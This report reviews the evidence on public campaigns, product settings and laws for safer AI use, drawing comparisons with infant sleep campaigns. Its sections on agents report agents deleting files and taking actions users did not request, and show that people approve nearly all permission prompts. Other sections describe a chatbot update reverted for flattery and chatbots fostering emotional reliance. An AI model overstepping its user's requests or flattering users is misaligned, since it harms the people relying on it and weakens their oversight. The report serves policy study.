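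Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could harm users directly. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel more alone when reminded that it is not a person. They suggest that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, and they cite a young person who expressed such a wish in a final message before dying by suicide. One case cannot show that a reminder would have made that wish stronger, but it is a reason to be careful about sending reminders during a conversation about loneliness or despair.

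Other researchers favor reminders. In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), researchers who studied people's accounts of chatbot dependence say that reminders within the chat could help, because some users do not know that chatbots aren't real. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, found that those who disclosed more to chatbots had lower well-being. It recommends making explicit that the chatbot is not a person, has no feelings and cannot replace human care.

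The two sides may be thinking of different users. A reminder could correct a confused teenager's mistake but give a lonely adult no new information. The wording of the reminder probably matters too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, four weeks with the warmer versions raised people's belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. Someone can know that a chatbot isn't human and still come to think that it cares, and the reminder "I am not human" does not contradict that belief.

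The closest experiment tested labels on single messages. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that people felt more heard after reading replies written by AI than by humans, but felt less heard if they learned that AI had written them. A label can therefore reduce the comfort people take from a message. That would be good if it led them to call a friend but bad if they had nobody to call, and the experiment did not track what participants did afterward. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want more research, and MSUToday (2026) reports that they hope it will identify the best phrasing. A company could test this by randomly varying the wording and timing of reminders, then asking users weeks later how lonely they were and whom they had talked to.

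### Medical answers and the gap between model and user

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 British adults short descriptions of medical problems and asked them what the condition might be and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, while the rest used whatever they would normally use.

When the researchers gave the models the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 percent. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and the right course of action less than 44.2 percent, no better than the control group.

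The models could already identify the condition in nearly every case, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap between the models' knowledge and users' answers. Users often left out symptoms, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they did not always include it in their answer. A campaign that told people only to distrust chatbots would not have fixed either problem. Advice to describe every symptom might have helped more, though the trial did not test it. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

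Misplaced trust is a separate problem. In 2025, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers written by doctors or by AI. Participants rated even inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow them. But they were stating intentions about an imaginary patient, and real patients might well call a doctor before changing a drug.

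### Warnings, sources and AI literacy lessons

ChatGPT displays a permanent notice that it can make mistakes. A post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute asks whether that warning is enough, given how readily people treat a fluent program as a person. The experiments suggest that a warning can make people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested a short lesson on ChatGPT with high school students. Some students, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. All the students then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations. The lesson did not significantly reduce this share, but it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. A longer course with practice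 might do better, since this lesson was only a text to read.

In a 2025 study of 400 adults, Jessica Bo and colleagues found something similar with several aids, including a disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain parts of an answer. The aids reduced overreliance on the model but generally did not help people rely on it at the right times.

In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on a model's incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. A campaign might therefore teach users to ask for a source and open it, but the experiment did not test whether people would remember to ask, because the researchers supplied the links.

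General distrust becomes a worse remedy as models improve. Suppose a model gives 90 right answers in 100, and a warning makes a user reject one answer in five at random. On average, the user avoids 2 wrong answers and loses 18 right ones, or 9 right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. If the model improves to 98 right answers in 100, the same user avoids 0.4 wrong answers and loses 19.6 right ones, or 49 lost for each one avoided.

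Asking a pharmacist before changing a dose avoids this problem, because the user does not have to judge the AI's answer and can still use it if it is right. The check takes a phone call. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who learn this rule follow it, or whether fewer of them take the wrong dose.

### Recognizing a cloned voice or calling back

People are poor at recognizing cloned voices. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80 percent of the time. They identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. In an earlier experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, 529 people spotted fake speech 73 percent of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. The two studies used different recordings, so the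 lower figure doesn't measure a decline, but listeners aren't getting better as the software keeps improving.

These participants were also calm and knew that some of the voices were fake. A grandparent who hears a crying grandchild ask for bail money is unlikely to do better.

These results strengthen the case for calling back instead of judging whether the voice is real. But there seems to be no published trial of the call-back rule or of family code words, which relatives agree on in advance to prove who they are. A useful trial would measure how many families still remember their word after a year and how many people ask for it when the caller sounds frightened.

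Research on older kinds of fraud gives some reason for optimism. In a field experiment published in 2014, Susanne Scheibe and colleagues had people warn past victims of telephone fraud about a scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer called them with a mock scam. Those who had been warned were less likely to accept it outright, even if the warning had described a different scam. Warnings about the same scam produced more flat refusals, but their effect weakened between two and four weeks, while the effect of warnings about a different scam did not.

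Scheibe's experiment is especially relevant to an AI campaign because it measured what people did on a real telephone call weeks after the lesson. Jeremy Burke and colleagues found in 2022 that short online lessons also made people less susceptible to investment fraud. The effect lasted at least three months, and up to six if people received a reminder at three months. A relative's apparent emergency leaves less time to think than an investment offer, so a lesson on calling back could have a smaller effect.

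### How carefully people review an agent's requests

Many AI agents ask for permission before deleting a file, sending a message or spending money. These requests protect users only if they read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 47.7 percent of survey respondents believed they read such requests carefully.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm replace one request with a plainly dangerous command while 1,053 paid testers were working on a coding task. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

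An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It missed 116, and the human testers caught 6 of those, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic sells the product and was justifying a new default setting. The testers' own files were not at risk, and people might check more carefully when their own work is at stake. The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is one of the few measurements of harm in this field, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

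*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking. The reports also describe approval requests that nobody could have judged, because they showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Better approval requests may help protect users. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

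| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

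Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance, since only 20 people saw each version. The researchers also had not registered their analysis in advance. The best version took twice as long as the simplest, which would add about 14 minutes a day for someone facing 50 requests. After a week of that, people might stop reading these requests too.

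### Setting limits in advance

A limit that a user sets once should not weaken in this way. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action and blocked 59.6 percent of the seven excessive actions. Anthropic's testers did much worse, though the tasks and the length of the sessions were very different.

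Another group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the risky cases were already under control, but the study did not test that explanation.

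Some of the approvals were reasonable. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they had not asked for but might well have welcomed. Only 12 of the 34 let it read private messages. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable.

The few people who chose "never" wrote 16 such rules, which blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered without requiring the user to read a prompt or do anything further. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 10 chose "never" for private data. A campaign could therefore ask people to name one thing that the agent must never touch. Advice to "stay in control" might lead more of them to choose "ask".

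A firm limit in a simulation works because the researchers' software enforces it. Yan also built a program that used a language model to sort real tools into such categories, and in a test it let through 14 percent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Giving an agent access to only one folder avoids that weakness if the operating system enforces the boundary. However, no trial seems to have taught ordinary users to do this and checked their settings later.

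### How the four habits compare

| Habit | Closest result from an experiment | Longest follow-up | Likely effect of better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to a person when in distress | Less loneliness after texting a peer or giving up AI | Two weeks after the trial | Chatbots become more appealing company |
| Check medical advice | A short lesson reduced trust in correct answers | Same session | Each check finds an error less often |
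| Call back before paying | None for the habit itself; warnings reduced acceptance of other scams | Up to six months, with a reminder | Little, since the user does not judge the voice |
| Limit what an agent can reach | "Never" rules blocked the actions they covered | Same session | Agents do more, so limits matter more |

Turning to a person has the best evidence that the behavior itself helps, because trials in which people texted a peer or gave up AI measured a change in how they felt. But the effect of giving up AI was small, and neither trial involved people in crisis. Researchers also arranged the behavior by pairing students or blocking software, so the trials do not show that advice alone would produce it. For AI agents, the evidence favors firm limits and automated checks over asking users to be vigilant. No trial shows that a lesson gets people to check AI medical advice more wisely.

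There is no direct evidence that calling back protects people, but it may be the most promising habit to test next. Calling a grandson's own number will usually reach him, so the open question is whether people would do it under pressure. Mock calls like Scheibe's could test this, with safeguards for anyone who might be badly frightened. If 20 percent of untrained people agreed to pay and a lesson cut that to 10 percent, a trial with about 400 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a quarter of the number of mothers in Moon's trial of safe sleep messages.

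## Campaigns, product settings and laws for AI users so far

Since September 2025, Singapore has been teaching the public something close to the call-back habit. Its "Stop and Check" campaign asks anyone who gets an unexpected call or message to check with an official source, a friend or a relative before responding (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *CSA Launches Sixth National Cybersecurity Campaign*, 2025). The campaign covers all kinds of scams, but the minister who launched it said AI was making them more persuasive (Abdullah, *Cyber-security campaign reminds public to Stop and Check*, 2025).

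A cartoon hedgehog with a red stop sign appears on television, at bus shelters and train stations, and on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. The agency also planned events around the city throughout 2026. The campaign repeats three older tips: use two-factor authentication and strong passphrases, update software promptly, and install anti-virus and anti-scam apps. The agency's *Stop and Check* campaign page links each tip to the main message. For example, someone who sees a warning that their phone is infected should stop and check whether it is real. This is a sensible way to cover more situations without teaching another habit.

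The agency does not seem to have published a budget or results. Scam losses in Singapore had already fallen by about 13 percent in the first half of 2025, before the launch, according to police figures. A further fall would therefore not by itself show that the campaign worked.

### What the other campaigns ask people to do

Luxembourg's campaign, "AI ≠ Human – Talk to a person", promoted the habit of turning to a person. The government's *AI ≠ Human* (2026) describes its plans for April to June 2026, aimed at people aged 12 to 30 and those around them. A robotic doll called René visited secondary schools, answered questions and directed pupils to support services. The government also used a website, social media, public advertising and influencers. In a survey that informed the campaign, 20 percent of young people said they used AI to feel less lonely, and about a quarter discussed personal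 topics with it that they would not share with other people.

Four of the campaign's five slogans describe AI, such as "AI can't hug you back". Only the fifth, "Talk to your kids before AI does", tells anyone what to do, and it is for parents. A lonely 15-year-old probably already knows that a chatbot can't hug anyone, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo raise much the same objection to "not human" reminders. René's referrals may have been more useful, because they gave pupils somewhere to go. Better Internet for Kids, a European online safety site, described the campaign after it ended but reported no results. The government could repeat its survey to see whether fewer young people now confide only in AI, but without a comparison group it could not tell whether the campaign was the reason.

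A British pilot campaign would be easier to evaluate, although it covers harmful online content, not AI. The UK government's *Is your child influenced by toxic content* announced the campaign, "You Won't Know until You Ask", in February 2026. Television and social media advertisements in Yorkshire and the Midlands encouraged parents to talk with their children about what they see online, and a website explained safety settings. Shortly before the campaign, half of the 1,105 parents polled, all with children aged 8 to 14, said they had never had such a conversation. The government chose two regions that resemble the rest of the country, so it could repeat the poll and compare parents there with parents elsewhere. It does not seem to have published a comparison.

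That pilot is the first of 27 actions in the UK government's *A Safe, Informed Digital Nation* (2026), a three-year plan for media literacy. Other actions include school lessons on deepfakes and continued work on a fraud campaign that, like Singapore's, tells people to stop and check whether an approach is genuine. The plan encourages but doesn't require departments to evaluate their projects with a toolkit from Ofcom, the communications regulator.

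Two other campaigns try to improve people's understanding of AI rather than teach a particular habit. The University of Sheffield's *Let’s Talk AI launches* describes a pilot, funded by a public research council, that puts comics about AI on bus stops and social media. Researchers developed the comics through workshops in Plymouth, Sheffield and the Morecambe Bay area, and a retired librarian, Margaret Colling, suggested the bus stops. She wants the pilot to become national policy, and she is probably right that bus stops reach people who would never attend a webinar. In Canada, MediaSmarts' *Canada’s First AI Literacy Day Launches March 27* (2026) lists seven topics for a single day, from chatbots to the effect of algorithms on democracy.

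*The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* (2026), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, has 11 tips containing 63 separate dos and don'ts. Most are reasonable, and the guide includes good advice on calling back and agreeing on a family code word. But a reader who starts at the beginning has to read more than 50 other instructions before reaching that advice.

| Campaign | Audience | Duration | Actions it asks for |
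|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and Check, Singapore | Everyone | More than a year | 1, plus 3 tips |
| AI ≠ Human, Luxembourg | Ages 12 to 30, and parents | 3 months | 2 |
| You Won't Know until You Ask, Britain | Parents of children aged 8 to 14 | About 2 months | 2 |
| Let's Talk AI, Britain | Everyone, in three places | Pilot | None in particular |
| AI Literacy Day, Canada | All ages | 1 day | None in particular |
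| The Everyday Guide, Australia | People unsure how to use AI | Permanent document | 63 |

The counts are approximate because one tip can contain two actions, and comparing a reference guide with a slogan is a little unfair. None of the six seems to have a published evaluation or total budget. "Stop and Check" is the most similar to the infant sleep campaigns because it has one simple action, a clear trigger and more than a year of repetition, but nobody knows whether people in Singapore now stop and check more often.

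### A "truth" campaign paid for by technology companies

*Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era* (2026), by former Federal Trade Commission advisers Gaurav Laroia and Charlotte Slaiman, proposes a much larger effort. States would spend part of the money they win from technology companies on public education about AI, once victims have been compensated. The model is the "truth" campaign, which the 1998 tobacco settlement paid for. Laroia and Slaiman argue that the public mostly hears about AI from the companies that sell it, which have little financial reason to tell users to be skeptical.

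Their longer memo, *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds* (2026), explains why the money would have to come from states. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, the law required the whole sum to go to the federal treasury. State attorneys general often have more freedom in how they spend a settlement. They used it, for example, after the opioid lawsuits, when companies had to pay into funds for treatment and prevention.

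In August 2026, soon after Laroia and Slaiman published their proposal, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay 47 states and several other jurisdictions up to $17.1 billion over harm to young users (Bond, 2026, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*). Meta must pay about $12 billion of that over ten years regardless of what its rivals do. David Holtgrave and colleagues estimated in 2009 that the "truth" campaign had cost about $324 million in its first three years. Spending at that rate for ten years would take about 9 percent of the $12 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

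But other people want the money too. In Valley News, a Vermont legislator proposes using part of her state's $92.7 million for a new privacy division in the attorney general's office. Laroia and Slaiman anticipated this difficulty, since many attorneys general's offices rely on settlements to pay for their work. The tobacco settlement is a discouraging precedent. States have usually spent only about 3 percent of their yearly income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking, and most of the companies' payments for the national campaign stopped after 2003.

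Laroia and Slaiman's proposal also credits the "truth" campaign with helping to cut teenage smoking from nearly 23 percent in 2000 to less than 2 percent today, but Farrelly and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the early decline to it. "Truth" also had a single message for teenagers, which was not to smoke, while the proposed fund would pay for advertising, research, school lessons, advice to workers and investigators for the states. When Colorado asked for a public education fund in the Google search monopoly case, the judge refused, partly because the state had not been specific about what the fund would do. A campaign to teach people to call back before paying would at least have a specific purpose.

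### Does teaching users let companies off?

Companies have often preferred campaigns about their customers' behavior to rules about their products. Packaging and drinks companies helped found Keep America Beautiful, which taught Americans not to litter while its backers fought laws on disposable containers. Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2022 that behavioral scientists had unintentionally helped such industries by seeking small changes in individuals when the real problem was the system around them.

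Some experimental evidence supports this concern. David Hagmann and colleagues reported in 2019 that people were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a nudge toward green energy, apparently because they thought the nudge would achieve much of the needed cut in emissions. When the researchers told them how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax recovered. A government that runs an AI campaign could likewise avoid some of the damage by being honest about how large an effect it expects.

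Safety advice can easily turn into a statement about blame, as it does in the Gradient Institute's guide. The guide says that accountability for harm falls on the people who used or deployed an AI system, "not the lab that built it". Courts have not settled this, and it is one of the questions in the California lawsuits against OpenAI. The guide's own example is more helpful to users: Air Canada, rather than its customer, was liable when the airline's chatbot gave the customer wrong information.

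Blame can also hurt bereaved parents, as Woolley warned in 1945. A parent whose child confided in a chatbot before dying could take "Talk to your kids before AI does" as an accusation.

Laroia and Slaiman can fairly reply that they want education in addition to lawsuits and stronger rules, with companies paying for it as part of a penalty. The "truth" advertisements also criticized tobacco companies, so they probably didn't make the public more forgiving of them. The objection applies better to campaigns that AI companies run themselves, or to a government that pays for posters because it doesn't intend to pass a law.

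### What companies have changed in their products

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025 and parental controls the following month. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of possible self-harm. These controls work only if parents find them and set them up. The head of Snapchat's parent company told the US Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2 percent, had accounts linked to a parent's. Alerts can also fail after parents have set up the controls, as Chakarian reported of ChatGPT in 2026.

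Crisis referral is the product feature closest to the advice to turn to a person. When a user mentions suicide, the chatbot gives a helpline number, but the user may not call it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, which responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If so, the feature worked as designed and he still did not get help. Connecting him directly to a counselor might have done more, though nobody can know.

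A company can also remove a precaution without users noticing. In 2025 Sonali Sharma and colleagues asked several generations of AI models the same medical questions and counted how many answers included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not a doctor. The share fell from 26.3 percent for 2022 models to just under 1 percent for 2025 models. For answers about medical images, it fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to about 1 percent.

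It is unclear how much users lost, because warnings do little to help people spot wrong answers and the newer models were also more accurate. Still, a campaign that taught people to ask a pharmacist before changing a dose would now get little support from the product.

### What California and New York require

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It defines them as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, think this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

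SB 243 requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027 they must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The state will publish these figures, which will count referral messages rather than people who called a helpline.

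The technology industry group TechNet opposed the bill. So did some child safety groups, which thought its exemptions favored the industry (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The following year California passed a much stricter law for children. Adam's Law, which bears Raine's first name, passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4 (California State Senate, *A Victory for Children*). OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026 along with other child safety bills, he said that parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms".

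New York's law, in force since November 2025, also covers adults. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell every user that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long one. State legislator Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it is AI, and that a reminder interrupts this. The New York State Senate's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires operators to try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025) was last revised in November 2025, so New York does not seem to have followed California in 2026.

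| | SB 243, California | New York | Adam's Law, California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | November 2025 | July 2027 |
| Who must get regular reminders | Users known to be minors | All users | Children |
| How often | Every 3 hours | At the start and every 3 hours | "Periodically" |
| Default time limit | None | None | 1 hour per session, 2 hours per day |
| Who can take a company to court | People injured by a violation | Attorney general | Public prosecutors; injured children or their parents |

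Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that New York can fine companies up to $15,000 a day, with the fines going to a suicide prevention fund that will support education and awareness. This is a small version of what Laroia and Slaiman propose, though, oddly, the fund gets money from fines only if companies break the law.

Adam's Law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), turns several precautions into product defaults. Besides the time limits, a chatbot must start with push notifications and memory of earlier conversations turned off for children (with some flexibility from age 16). Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account. These defaults are a large improvement on optional controls if only 2 percent of families would otherwise use them. The three-hour reminder also becomes irrelevant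 for most children, because their session would end after one hour.

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. A phone can pass on the age range entered when its owner set up the account. For websites, Eichen and Leong expect rules by the end of 2026 that may require companies to estimate a user's age from their face or check an identity document.

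Some of the law's bans support the habits that a campaign would teach. Companies must take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a safety concern. They must also prevent it from trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless it is a regulated medical device. The law also requires a kind of education campaign. Companies must promote parental controls with reminders and tutorials, and test by 2028 whether representative parents and children can find and use the safety features. None of the six public campaigns seems to have such a requirement.

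The law has some gaps. The two-hour daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it can move to another company's chatbot. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law lets them give the child direct access to a crisis line instead, unless they learn that the child has already come to serious harm. There also seems to be a six-month gap, because the law removes the old three-hour reminder for minors in January 2027 but the duties that replace it begin only in July.

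### The Rock 'n Play and the 2022 law

Some products also contradicted the infant sleep campaigns' advice. In 2009 the toy company Fisher-Price began selling the Rock 'n Play Sleeper, a padded, rocking seat that held a baby on its back at an angle of about 30 degrees, although pediatricians advised a firm, flat surface. On an incline, a baby's head can fall forward and close its airway, and a baby who rolls over may be unable to get free. Canadian regulators would not let the company sell it as a sleeper, but American regulators did.

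A congressional investigation in 2021 found that Fisher-Price had done no research before launching its Rock 'n Play inclined sleeper to establish that babies could safely sleep at an angle. Parents could reasonably have assumed that a well-known company had checked. The company recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers in April 2019, after reports of more than 30 deaths. By January 2023 regulators knew of about 100 deaths, at least eight of which happened after the recall, since many families had kept their sleepers or bought them secondhand.

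Congress then passed the Safe Sleep for Babies Act, which since November 2022 has banned the sale of padded crib bumpers and of infant sleepers with an incline of more than 10 degrees. Pediatricians had advised against bumpers since 2011, but shops kept selling them, and in the 2015 survey of mothers bumpers were still among the most common kinds of soft bedding. Parents can still put a blanket in the crib, though, and a product law can't make them lay a baby on its back.

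The ban probably had little effect on the national death rate, because a hundred deaths in about ten years is roughly 0.3 percent of the sudden unexpected infant deaths in the United States over that time. Regulators could still justify the recall because they could link deaths to one product with an identifiable fault, and parents had flat cribs to use instead.

### Recalling AI companions

*Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), published by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, argues for treating AI companions in much the same way. It describes three kinds of harm to children. Companions may lack safeguards against suicide or sexual exploitation, they use flattery and other addictive features to keep users talking, and they may replace the friendships through which children learn social skills. Most laws deal only with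 the first. A proposed federal law, the GUARD Act, would deal with all three by barring minors from AI companions.

But people resist bans. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) therefore suggests calling them recalls, which are already familiar for cars and medicines. A company would have to withdraw its product from children until it could prove it safe. Most recalls are voluntary, but the possibility of a compulsory one gives companies a reason to test carefully. A compulsory recall would also help a company that wants to make its chatbot less addictive but fears losing users to competitors. Meta's settlement is some evidence that companies have this fear, since $5 billion of the total depends on its rivals accepting similar terms, and Meta publicly urged them to do so.

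The recall argument seems to have no detailed published reply, but critics of age limits on social media have raised objections that would apply to it. In Bond's report, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says he is concerned about children's right to speak and find information online, and about companies collecting more personal data to check ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, another such group, opposed California's social media law for similar reasons. A ban on AI companions could also take away something useful. Some patients in the Danish study seemed to use chatbots constructively, though they were psychiatric patients, not children in general.

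The word "recall" also fits these bans imperfectly. Fisher-Price recalled a product for everyone because of a specific fault. The proposed bans would leave the same chatbot available to adults, and a company that fixed its product would not necessarily be allowed to offer it to children again. A regulator would first have to decide what counts as proof of safety. Brookings notes that approval takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Even a much faster process would need a test that predicts harm over months of conversation, and no such test seems to exist yet.

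In one way, an AI model is easier to recall than an infant sleeper, because a company can withdraw it from every user at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In August it replaced GPT-4o, but many users complained that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI soon brought it back for paying customers. Under a recall system like the one Brookings proposes, a regulator would have had a say in whether children could use the model again.

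## What an AI campaign could prevent and whether the effect would show

For each SIDS death avoided, about 1,100 fewer American babies were placed to sleep on their fronts. CDC's *Advance Report of Final Natality Statistics, 1992* gives 4,065,014 births, and CDC's *Latest Birth Statistics for the Nation Released* gives 3,891,494 for 1996. SIDS deaths fell from 4,891 to 3,050 between those years, according to *Infant Mortality and SIDS Rate (1983-2005)*, so the rate fell from 1.20 to 0.78 per 1,000 births. At the old rate, about 1,630 more babies would have died of SIDS in 1996. The share of babies placed on their fronts had fallen by 46 percentage points, or about 1.8 million babies a year. Dividing 1.8 million by 1,630 gives about 1,100 babies per death avoided.

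This figure is rough and assumes that sleeping position accounted for the whole fall. If it accounted for only 70 percent, as researchers in Tasmania concluded for their island, the figure rises to about 1,600. An earlier CDC report put front sleeping in 1992 at 78 percent instead of 70, which would give about 1,300. Using Gilbert and colleagues' odds ratio of 2.95 instead gives about 1,000.

### The prevention paradox

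If that odds ratio is right, moving a baby from its front to its back lowered the baby's risk of SIDS from about 1.5 in 1,000 to 0.5 in 1,000. Of every 1,000 families who made the change, 999 would have had the same outcome without it, and nobody can identify the one family whose baby it saved.

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called this the prevention paradox. In his words, quoted in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, a measure that "brings much benefit to the population offers little to each participating individual". His other examples included vaccination and seat belts. He thought the paradox explained why health advice so often fails, since people mostly act for large, immediate rewards. Doctors get discouraged too, because patients who never fall ill have no reason to thank them.

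Rose also showed that most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk. In the figures he used, the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome was 0.7 in 1,000 for a mother under 30 and 13 in 1,000 for a mother aged 40 to 44. But women under 30 had 78 percent of all babies, so about half of the babies with the syndrome were born to them and only 13 percent to mothers over 40.

Anyone planning an AI campaign would have to decide whether to address everyone or only people at high risk. In the invented population of a million described earlier, 100,000 people in distress had 50 suicides a year and the other 900,000 had 45. If a safe habit cut each person's risk by a tenth, 20,000 people in distress would have to adopt it to avoid one death a year, compared with 200,000 of the others. Addressing only people in distress would prevent ten times as many deaths per person who adopted the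 habit, but it would do nothing about nearly half of the deaths.

*The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* recommends balancing the two approaches where the paradox holds. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes a possible moral conflict between them, because protecting the most vulnerable and doing the most good overall may require different policies. Doctors advising on infant sleep largely avoided this choice because the advice cost little enough to give to everyone. For AI users, the extra efficiency probably favors concentrating on people in distress in places where someone can find them, such as clinics and schools.

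### Three guesses at the benefit

The same calculation for a risky AI habit requires knowing how many people have the habit, how many would give it up, how many come to harm, and how much the habit multiplies the risk. For infant sleep, this information came from a telephone survey, birth and death certificates, and case-control studies.

The data on AI are fragmentary. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* cites a Bipartisan Policy Center survey which found that 3 in 10 adults use digital tools, including chatbots, for mental health. That figure includes people who use a meditation app, so it doesn't show how many confide only in a chatbot. No study has measured how much this changes the risk of suicide, and nobody counts the deaths in which it played a part.

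It is still possible to see what different inputs would imply. The version of the attributable fraction used earlier starts from people who came to harm. If *p* is the share of the whole population with the habit and *R* is the number by which the habit multiplies the risk, the same fraction is

attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Multiplying this by the share of people who give up the habit gives the expected fall in harm. The first three columns of the table are illustrations, not estimates. They show a hypothetical campaign against confiding only in a chatbot when in distress, in a country with 49,000 suicides a year, about as many as in the United States. The last column applies the same formula to infant sleep.

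| | Low | Middle | High | US infant sleep, 1992–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the habit | 2% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Habit multiplies risk by | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.95 |
| Attributable fraction | 0.2% | 4.8% | 37.5% | 58% |
| Share of them who give it up | 5% | 10% | 30% | 66% |
| Fall in deaths | 0.01% | 0.48% | 11% | 38% |
| Deaths avoided per year | 5 | 230 | 5,500 | 1,800 |
| People who change per death avoided | 68,000 | 14,000 | 5,400 | 1,000 |

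For infant sleep, the formula predicts a slightly larger fall in the rate than the actual fall, which was 35 percent on the final figures. For AI, the high guess gives about a thousand times as many avoided deaths as the low one, and the evidence cannot rule out either. It also cannot rule out a multiplier below 1, which would mean that confiding in a chatbot protects people on average and that advice against it would lead to more deaths.

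The attributable fraction shrinks quickly as a habit becomes less common or less dangerous. In the high column, where 30 percent of people have the habit and it triples the risk, the fraction is 37.5 percent. If only 2 percent had the habit, the fraction would be 3.8 percent. If 30 percent had it but it raised the risk by only a tenth, the fraction would be 2.9 percent.

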